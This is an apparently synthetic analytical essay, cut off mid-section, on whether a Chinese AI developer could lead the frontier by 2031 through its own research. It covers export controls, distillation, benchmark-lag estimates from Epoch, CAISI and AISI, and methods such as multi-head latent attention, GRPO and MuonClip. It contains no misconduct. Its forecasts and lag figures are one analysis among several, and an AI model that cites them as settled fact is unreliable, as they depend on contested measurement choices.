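# Could a Chinese AI laboratory lead the frontier through its own research by 2031? Export controls, distillation and American policy shocks

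## What the question asks

Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu hosted a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked four prominent Chinese researchers how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be a Chinese team in three to five years. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave the best-known answer, which Liu reports as "below 20 percent" in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

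The question concerns general-purpose AI models, which are programs that answer questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks from instructions in ordinary language. American companies have made the strongest models so far, and the best Chinese models have followed some months behind. American export controls require a licence to supply certain chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese companies, and they prevent those companies from getting the most advanced chips. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed close enough that people ask Li's question again after each strong release.

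Lin's wording is imprecise. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he asks about "the world's most advanced AI company", while The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* has him giving odds on a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic. These are different events, since a Chinese company could overtake Anthropic while Google stayed ahead of both. A company could also be the most advanced by revenue or number of users with a second-rate model. A question precise enough to be given a probability has to be about a model. The question here is whether, by December 2031, five years from December 2026, a Chinese developer will have the most capable general-purpose AI model in the world and will have got there by its own research.

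### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Training sets these values in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, and after each batch of predictions an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Over trillions of fragments, this gives the model broad knowledge of language, facts and computer code, but does not make it reliable at carrying out tasks.

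Laboratories use reinforcement learning (RL) for that: the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores. The method works best where a computer can check the result. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, gave an example at the Beijing summit. After his company released its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025, users asked it to build a playable version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies* from one instruction, and its code was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments, in which a model can write code, run it and get the result back, and used them for RL along with some worked examples.

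All this takes compute, the computing work used to develop and run models, and the final training run is only part of it. A laboratory cannot know in advance which mixture of data or which change to the network will help, so it tries ideas on small models first. Lin told the same audience that Alibaba kept a model of 1.8 billion parameters for this because it could not run every experiment on one of 7 billion. Small trials can mislead, because some ideas help more as training grows. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of the Transformer, the Google network design that most current language models use. Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, finds that most compute spending at AI laboratories goes to experiments, including at small Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu. The relevant measure for original research is therefore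 R&D compute, which covers both the experiments and the final run.

A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and offer access through a website or programming interface, as the leading American laboratories mostly do. Or it can release an open-weight model, publishing the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Most leading Chinese developers have done this at some point, partly for commercial reasons. Liu's sources mention cheaper development, customers for cloud services, and Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software.

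Openness is a poor guide to who will lead, though, and the best models may not stay open. Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max. On 3 December 2026 the start-up DeepSeek published a policy that makes the release of future weights depend on a risk assessment, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes. According to Inc. Russia, the strictest of the policy's three levels applies to any model that matches the leading closed systems in at least one dangerous field, such as cyberattacks. A DeepSeek model good enough to lead the world would very probably fall under that level.

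### The developers

Eight companies account for most of the Chinese side of the contest.

| Developer | What it is | Models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Start-up whose R1 model caused a worldwide stir in January 2025 | DeepSeek V4.1 |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up under Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | Tsinghua University spin-off of 2019, on the Hong Kong exchange since January 2026 | GLM-5.3 |
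| MiniMax | Start-up, on the Hong Kong exchange since the same month | MiniMax M3.1 |
| Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud company with its own chip unit | Qwen4-Max |
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok and of the chatbot Doubao | Doubao Seed 2.1 |
| Tencent | Owner of the messaging app WeChat | Hunyuan 4 |
| Xiaomi | Maker of phones and electric cars | MiMo-V2.6 |

Their main American rivals are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, also train very large models.

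### Four things people call leading

Chinese models already top leaderboards. Kimi K3 took first place in front-end coding (building web pages) on the evaluation platform Arena (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). A few weeks earlier, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese model in the global top three of a major benchmark (Shen, 2026, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*). Alibaba claims that Qwen4-Max beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests (The Straits Times, *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*).

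Benchmark results depend heavily on the choice of test, and companies choose their own. Moonshot published 35 benchmark scores for K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through tools over many steps). None tested cybersecurity or very long documents, and there was little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems that Moonshot had left out, K3 scored below an OpenAI model seven months older. The state newspaper Global Times, in *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026), celebrated Chinese models taking the top four places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That ranking measures usage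 rather than capability, and people use cheap models for plenty of work that does not need the best one.

Having the best released model is a stronger claim, and it needs a broad measure that combines many kinds of test. The released models together form the public frontier. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation project, combines a different set of tasks. In its November results, reported in HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 73.62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was again the best Chinese entry, with 61.46. The leading American company can therefore differ between broad measures even when no Chinese company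 leads on any of them. If a Chinese model came first on only one broad index, that would be weak evidence of a lead.

The frontier proper also includes models that the public cannot use. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff were using a version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, but the company did not launch it until 7 April, so for six weeks outsiders could not have known where the frontier stood. Restricted releases make the frontier even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved organisations can use Mythos. A Chinese model might therefore beat Fable on a cybersecurity test only because the safeguards limited Fable's answers.

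Finally, to lead, a laboratory must have the most capable model on a broad measure and keep that place for at least six months. It must take first place by December 2031, but the six months may run into 2032. A company can hold first place for a few weeks just because of when it releases a model, since laboratories release models at irregular intervals and whoever released last has an advantage. K3 came out 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, and by 9 November Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 twice. DeepSeek's dated list of its own releases shows five models or model updates between April and October 2026 (DeepSeek, 2025).

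Six months is a convention. A shorter period would count too many leads that were accidents of timing, though there is a case for one. Epoch AI expects that laboratories with the best models will increasingly use them to speed up their own research, in which case even a brief lead could grow.

### Routes to the lead

Epoch AI describes three ways a laboratory with little compute can narrow the gap with its rivals. It can find better methods faster than they do, replicate their methods, or train on their models' outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch AI judges that only the first offers a chance of overtaking the frontier. This is close to a matter of logic, since a method or an answer can only be copied if someone else already has it. Followers can still be very quick, and several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first, o1.

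Fast-following covers every such use of a leader's earlier work, whether distillation, copied methods or purchased training data. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and now leads AI research at Tencent, told the Beijing panel that China can replicate almost any discovery quickly and often improve on it. He thought the core problem it still has to solve is perhaps whether it can lead a new paradigm. China could be good at replication and still unable to lead, so a short lag is weaker evidence of a future lead than it looks. But, as Epoch AI also points out, a laboratory that has caught up cheaply is better placed to overtake later.

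Theft differs from fast-following in what a laboratory obtains. Distillation gives it a model's answers, whereas stealing weights gives it the model itself and stealing research secrets gives it unpublished methods. A laboratory with stolen weights can at best match the one it stole from. To overtake it, the laboratory would have to improve the model through research or more compute.

A Chinese company could also come first because its rivals slowed down. American laboratories might agree to slow their work, or their government might order them to stop. Government directives have already had this effect on a small scale, leading to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

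A laboratory leads by research alone if it reaches the lead through its own methods, data and training, without training on American models' outputs or using stolen weights or secrets. It may still use published research, since every AI company does, and American companies build on Chinese papers too. A lead by research alone is one kind of Chinese lead, so its probability cannot exceed that of a Chinese lead by any route. The difference between the two is the probability of a lead that depends on fast-following, theft or American slowdowns.

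### Three test cases

Suppose a Chinese laboratory distils American models for years, then in 2030 discovers a training method that nobody else has and uses it to take the lead. The research and the lead are both real, but whether the lead counts as the result of the laboratory's research alone depends on how it built the winning model. The lead does not count if the laboratory built that model on earlier ones that had learned from American outputs, or on data that such models wrote, because part of its ability then came from American models. It counts if the laboratory trained the model from scratch on its own data.

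This is arguably lenient, because the revenue and experience from years of distilling helped make the discovery possible. But almost every company in the field has profited from its rivals in some such way, and ancestry is at least a fact about the model, though one that outsiders can rarely check. Text from American models is now scattered across the public web, and picking some of it up by accident does not count as distillation. Using an American model to grade a Chinese model's answers during training does count, because the grades are outputs too; scaling01 draws the line in the same place.

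A laboratory that trains by its own methods on rented American chips meets the condition of doing its own research, because chips, like electricity, are an input and carry none of a rival model's abilities into the new one. This would be true even if the rental broke American export rules, since that would not change who did the research. But relying on rented chips does affect how likely such a lead is. Chinese companies have long rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce has recently tightened its rules on the practice. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases as a result. A foreign government that controls the hardware could end the lead before the six months were up.

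In the remaining case, a Chinese laboratory comes first only because American laboratories have stopped releasing models. If they keep developing better models in private, the Chinese laboratory has the best public model but does not lead the frontier. In July 2026 scaling01 thought this was already happening in a mild form, and that K3 looked so strong partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models while the law on releasing them was unsettled. That was one analyst's inference, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

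If American laboratories also stop development, the Chinese laboratory has the most capable model in existence, and after six months it has a lead. That lead does not come from research alone, even if the laboratory never used an American model's output, because it depends on its rivals having stopped. A partial slowdown is harder to score. The fairest test is to extend the earlier American trend and ask whether the Chinese model would have beaten the models that trend implies, but the trend would be several years old by then, and reasonable people could extend it differently.

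## Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models

American models rank first on the commonly used broad indexes. Published estimates of how far the best Chinese model trails them range from just over one month to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people compare, and most broad measures give a gap of five to eight months.

### From scores to months

The lag is the number of months from when an American model reaches a given level of capability to when the first Chinese model does. Computing it requires a scale that covers several generations of models, which no single test provides. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is the product of a particular era. A test that distinguished well between the models of 2024 may be too easy to distinguish between those of 2026.

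The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. Its method, item response theory, assumes that a person's chance of answering an exam question depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. As scaling01 explains, the ECI has one number for each model, its capability C, and two for each benchmark, a difficulty D and a slope s. In the standard form of such models, the predicted score is

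score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 percent on it. A steep slope (s) means that the benchmark separates models of similar strength sharply. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

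Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it scores 157.33 points in the data that Epoch AI used in September. The American frontier stood at 156.22 when GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February and rose to 158.55 with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. K3 therefore roughly matched the American frontier of 133 to 161 days earlier, a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Linear interpolation between the two American scores gives 4.9 months. This estimate is somewhat less precise than it looks, because the 90 percent range for K3's score is 154.74 to 159.70, which alone could shift the gap by about two months in either direction.

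The same gap in points represents more time when the frontier is advancing slowly. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that pace, one point equals 26 days of progress. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so one point equaled two months.

A follower can also take a long time to catch up because it stalls just below the leader's level. DeepSeek-R1 was 3 points below OpenAI's o1 when it came out on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek's improved version in May was still 0.7 points below. The first Chinese model to pass o1 was a Qwen3 reasoning model from Alibaba on 25 July, more than seven months after o1's release. Yet when R1 came out, the American frontier had reached R1's level only one to four months earlier. Scaling01 calls that lag the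 backward-looking gap, and the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level the forward-looking gap. Most headlines report the backward-looking gap, which doesn't require a forecast.

The forward-looking gap is known for levels that Chinese models have already reached. These are the lags, calculated from Epoch AI's September data, for some of the models that set American records.

| American model | ECI | Released | First Chinese model at that level | Lag (months) |
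|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6.2 |
| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
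| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | March 2026 | None by mid-August 2026 | More than 5 |

Part of the fall from 9.4 months to 5.3 may reflect a real narrowing of the gap, but the latest figures in such a table are bound to be on the short side. A lag can be measured only once Chinese laboratories have reached a given level, so a recent level that will take them a year to reach has no figure yet.

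Percentage gaps are even less informative about time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). For the same month, Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* puts Claude Fable 5 about 17 percent ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. Converting either figure into months requires knowing how fast that score was rising.

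### Published estimates

Epoch AI has also directly compared the two countries, using data up to December 2025. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum is shorter than the 18 months in the table because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores as new results come in. If DeepSeek-V2 counts as equal to GPT-4, the lag is 14 months. In the September scores, however, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, so the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 is a Qwen model released four months later, which makes the lag 18 months.

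The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for the American government. In spring 2026 it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. CAISI placed it near GPT-5, whereas DeepSeek had presented it as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both less than three months old. V4 Pro almost matched the best American models in mathematics but was weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development.

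The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda, and as an American agency it does have an interest in how Chinese models are judged. But Epoch AI's figures support CAISI's finding on V4 Pro, which scores 149.24 on the ECI, just under the 150 of GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. CAISI's choice of model is easier to criticise. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model to date, but Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores 151.00. By that measure, the best Chinese model that week was five to six and a half months behind.

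Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is the best case for comparing methods because so many people tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) again uses item response theory to combine tests of software engineering, science, mathematics and cybersecurity. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores.

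The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models only on cyberattacks. AISI gave them 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. It also had them attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lags for this one model were as follows.

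| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | American model it matched | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's own claim, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 1 to 2 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Hindustan Times | A model of February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 |
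| ECI, from Epoch AI's data | Between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 7 to 8 |

Two governments independently matched GLM-5.2 with the same American model on short cyber tasks, which is good evidence that the four-month lag is real for that kind of work. AISI treats its seven-month estimate from the simulated network as weaker evidence because it had few such scenarios. It also could not tell whether a model failed there because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks was four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months over most of 2025.

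The gap may have stopped shrinking there. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that the next Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, is where the closed American frontier was six to seven months earlier. AISI used a different method, so comparing its range with this estimate is not enough to show that the trend has reversed. Tom's Hardware cites what is probably the same result as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. But Barry's figure covers only cybersecurity, measured on a version of the ECI that Epoch AI built for that field, and does not estimate the general lag.

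Several other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. These figures estimate the Chinese lag only while the best open-weight model is also the best Chinese one, and they leave out any Chinese flagship whose developer keeps the weights private. The estimated lag also depends on how the gap is converted into months. Epoch AI gives the same average gap as 8 ECI points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year. It presumably calculated the four months from the release dates of particular models rather than from a trend line.

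The news outlet Tom's Hardware also suggests that tighter controls on chips and distillation could widen the lag to nine months, though this is a projection rather than a measurement.

### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, with results on private tests, whose questions are kept secret. According to an account in Hindustan Times, Chinese models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. He thinks Chinese laboratories appear, perhaps unwittingly, to "teach to the test". A laboratory can do this without cheating if it picks reinforcement learning tasks that resemble well-known benchmarks, because its model then improves faster on those benchmarks than on work in general. Published questions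 can also end up in the training data.

CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this account. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

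Tuning is probably not the whole explanation. The two tests also rank American models differently. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87 to 81 on the public programming test but lost by 61 to 78 on the private one. The tests may measure different skills. The private test is also harder, and hard tests spread models' scores further apart. In an example from Exame that has nothing to do with secrecy, GLM-5.2 scored 81 against 85 for Opus 4.8 on tasks in a computer terminal, but 13 against 26 on long programming projects.

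Still, the private tests deserve more weight here, because a laboratory that leads the world has to be better at problems nobody has set before. If the trailing laboratory has tuned its models to familiar problems, a lag measured on those problems will be too short. The ECI draws partly on public benchmarks, so its lags may be somewhat too short for the same reason.

Testers' choices can instead make the gap look wider. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and says that it may slightly underestimate them. CAISI used a special instruction from Zhipu for the mathematics questions. GLM-5.2's scores on those questions were 5 to 10 percent lower without the instruction, so a tester who did not know about it would have reported a wider gap.

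Models that the public cannot use are a further source of error. Scaling01 estimates the ECI score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff already had on 24 February 2026, at 161. The first model in Epoch AI's data to reach that level is GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, so American capability reached it about two months earlier than public releases suggest. Chinese laboratories also test their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays distorts the measured gap. Scaling01 believes that American companies test for safety more thoroughly, and that this could add another month to the true gap. No comparable information exists on when Chinese laboratories finish their models, so the size of this correction is unknown.

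### Kimi K3 on three rankings

Within hours of its launch, Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's coding leaderboard, where users vote between different models' answers. No Chinese model had held that place before, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and ninth on the ECI in Epoch AI's September data.

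The three rankings differ mainly because they measure different things, not because K3 fell from first to ninth over one summer. Only one of the eight models above K3 on the ECI, Claude Opus 5, came out after it, so K3 would have been eighth on the day of its release. Arena's board tests one kind of coding, at which K3 is excellent. Scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is also strong at these. The ECI gives more weight to subjects such as advanced mathematics, where K3 did poorly.

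The choice of index changes the lag as much as the rank. Using the Artificial Analysis scores, scaling01 estimates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for K3, or 2.9 months with fitted trend lines. Using the ECI, the same analyst estimates 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 with trend lines. The ECI is the better guide for a question about the most capable general-purpose model, because it does not depend on anyone's view of which tasks matter most.

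A model can also rank high without being in a strong position. DeepSeek-R1 was second in the world on the ECI when it came out, behind o1, but had fallen to seventh by 16 April 2025. K3's eighth place is lower, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had models above it, and every Google model in Epoch AI's data scored lower. Cloutier and colleagues add that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue.

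By late November K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Part of that gap comes from changes Artificial Analysis had made to its method in the preceding weeks. Chinese models do worse on some of the tests it added, including one for how often a model makes things up. The change in the gap between July and November is therefore not a reliable measure of American progress.

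But American models improved a great deal in the meantime. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 when it was released on 9 November, 5 points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, but this moved scores by only about one point on average. The trend since 2024 would have put the frontier at about 168 that week. Scaling01 estimates that Moonshot's models gain 13.8 points a year. If they continue at that pace from K3's score, one of them will reach 174 around October 2027, eleven months after Fable 5.2. K3.1 Pro may already be ahead of that schedule, and a single new model could make the eleven-month estimate obsolete.

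### What a steady lag implies

Suppose that Chinese models always score what American models scored seven months earlier. As long as American scores keep rising, Chinese scores stay below them, whether the pattern is extended to 2031 or 2050. If American scores rise by 14 points a year, the gap is a constant 8 points or so. If American progress speeds up, the gap in points widens even though the lag is still seven months. Scaling01's trend lines for the ECI follow this pattern and do not cross.

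The same analyst's trend lines for American and Chinese models do cross on the Artificial Analysis index, in late 2027. That forecast relies on the index on which K3 did better, and on a few months when Chinese scores rose unusually fast. The November results count against it. Distillation may also be part of the reason the gap was small earlier, and distillation alone cannot produce a lead.

Yet a small difference in pace would be enough for Chinese models to catch up on the ECI. To close 8 points in the five years from December 2026, they would have to gain 1.6 points a year more than American models, or 15.6 points a year if American models gain 14. The data cannot rule out a difference that small. From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year and the best American score by about 13. Starting from Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 instead, the figures are 20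 and 16, which means the gap was narrowing. Scaling01's estimate of Anthropic's own pace also drops from 25 points a year to 18 when Mythos Preview is left out. Because the trends depend so much on the starting date and on single models, extending them five years is unreliable.

A lead has to last six months, so catching up with American models would not be enough. No model since GPT-4 has stayed first on the ECI for that long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed first for about a year and that o1 had the second-longest run, at a little over three months. Companies have stayed first for longer by replacing their own models before rivals overtook them. OpenAI did so from April to November 2025 with a series of models from o3 to GPT-5 Pro. A Chinese laboratory would need either a similar series or one model so strong that rivals took half a year to catch up. At the present pace, such a model would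 have to start about 7 points above the American trend. K3 started 6 points below it, so the laboratory would have to gain 13 points, which is almost a year of American progress.

Earlier trends do not predict jumps of that size. The clearest break in the trend so far came with reasoning models in September 2024, which more than doubled the frontier's rate of improvement. Extending the trend for models without reasoning to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162. An American company released the first reasoning models, including o1-mini, and the first Chinese model to outscore o1-mini was DeepSeek-R1, four months later. If a Chinese laboratory had found the method first and kept it secret, no one could have predicted this from the scores of early 2024.

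## What Chinese laboratories have discovered themselves

Chinese laboratories have produced methods that developers in other countries use. Most of these methods reduce the memory or computation a model needs, but the largest changes of direction in the field have come from OpenAI and Google.

Comparing published work favours the Chinese side, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish long technical reports while the leading American companies reveal little about how they build their current models. The American companies may have found the same savings earlier without publishing them. The published record is good evidence that Chinese researchers do original work, but it isn't enough to determine whether they do more of it than their American rivals.

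### Multi-head latent attention

A language model works on fragments of text called tokens. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To process a new token, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every earlier token to get a relevance score for each, then adds up the earlier tokens' values, weighted by those scores. Each layer has many heads that do this in parallel, with different keys and values. The program stores the earlier keys and values to avoid recomputing them. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) explains that this store, called the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the text and becomes a memory bottleneck.

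Grouped-query attention, a common remedy, makes several heads share the same keys and values, at some cost in quality. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the company introduced in 2024, compresses the information instead. If h is the layer's description of a token, a learned matrix D turns it into a much shorter list c:

c = D h

The program stores only c, which has 512 numbers. Another learned matrix, K, can turn c back into the key for a given head. But the program never has to rebuild the key, because the score for a query q comes out the same either way:

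q · (K c) = (Kᵀ q) · c

It multiplies the new query once by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, and compares the result directly with every stored c. A similar rearrangement works for the values.

Models usually record word order by rotating each token's key through an angle that depends on the token's position, but this rotation interferes with the rearrangement. DeepSeek therefore stores position separately, in 64 extra numbers that all heads share. With the 512 numbers in c, that makes 576 per token in each layer (*NVFP4-MLA*, 2026).

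A typical grouped-query design stores 2,048 numbers (eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each), 3.6 times as many as MLA. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the cache of DeepSeek-V3 at 70 kilobytes per token, against 192 to 328 for models with grouped-query attention. A text of 100,000 tokens then takes 7 gigabytes instead of 19 to 33. These figures cover only the size of the cache, because an attempt to measure the benefit on a running system failed due to problems with the software for MLA.

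### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's best-known contribution to reinforcement learning removes one of the models that training used to require. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to whether each attempt scored better or worse than expected. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict the score. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train well because it has to make a prediction at every token, while an answer normally gets a single score at the end.

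*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the prediction with an average. The model answers the same question many times, 64 times in DeepSeek's experiment, and a reward model scores each answer. The advantage A of an answer is its score r compared with the rest of its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 16 answers score 1 and the other 48 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each good answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each bad one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the good answers more probable and the bad ones less probable, with limits that keep each update small. If all 64 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

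DeepSeek called the saving in training resources significant. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO keeps three copies of the model in memory and GRPO keeps two, but GRPO often needs far more answers per question. In DeepSeek's first test, which used about 144,000 mathematics questions, GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the use of GRPO for the general-purpose V3 model, and DeepSeek still used it for V4 in 2026.

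### MuonClip

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each weight. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, treats each matrix of weights as a whole. A proposed change M to a matrix typically acts strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest. Mathematicians write this as

M = U Σ Vᵀ

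where U and V hold the directions and Σ their strengths. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, so that every direction gets the same strength. Computing U and V exactly would be slow, and Muon instead gets close to the result by repeating a short series of matrix multiplications.

Researchers at Moonshot then tested Muon on models with billions of parameters. It reached the same final error as AdamW with about 52 percent of the training compute. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites this result but finds mixed evidence for using Muon in training after pretraining.

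In larger models, Muon caused attention scores to keep growing, which can make training unstable. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each head after every update. If the score exceeds a threshold, QK-Clip shrinks that head's query and key matrices to bring it back near the threshold. Since a score is the product of a query and a key, shrinking both by 29 percent halves it. Moonshot named the combination MuonClip and used it to train a model with a trillion parameters.

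The saving of nearly half therefore comes from Muon, which was invented outside China, and Moonshot's contribution was to make it work at scale. DeepSeek did this in a different way when it trained V4 with Muon. It rescales the queries and keys before each comparison, so it did not need the clipping.

### Attention over a million tokens

Attention takes a lot of computation in long texts because the model compares every token with all earlier ones. A text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. This matters for reasoning models and agents, which produce very long records of their own work.

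DeepSeek's answer, in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is probably the most important Chinese method of 2026. It alternates two kinds of attention layer. Layers with compressed sparse attention work in three steps:

1. The layer merges the keys and values of a small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry. The entry is a weighted average with learned weights, and it also draws on the group before.
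2. A small scoring network, the indexer, estimates how relevant each entry is to the new token. With several queries q and learned weights w, the score for an entry with key k is the sum of w × max(0, q · k).
3. The layer keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring entries and applies ordinary attention to those alone.

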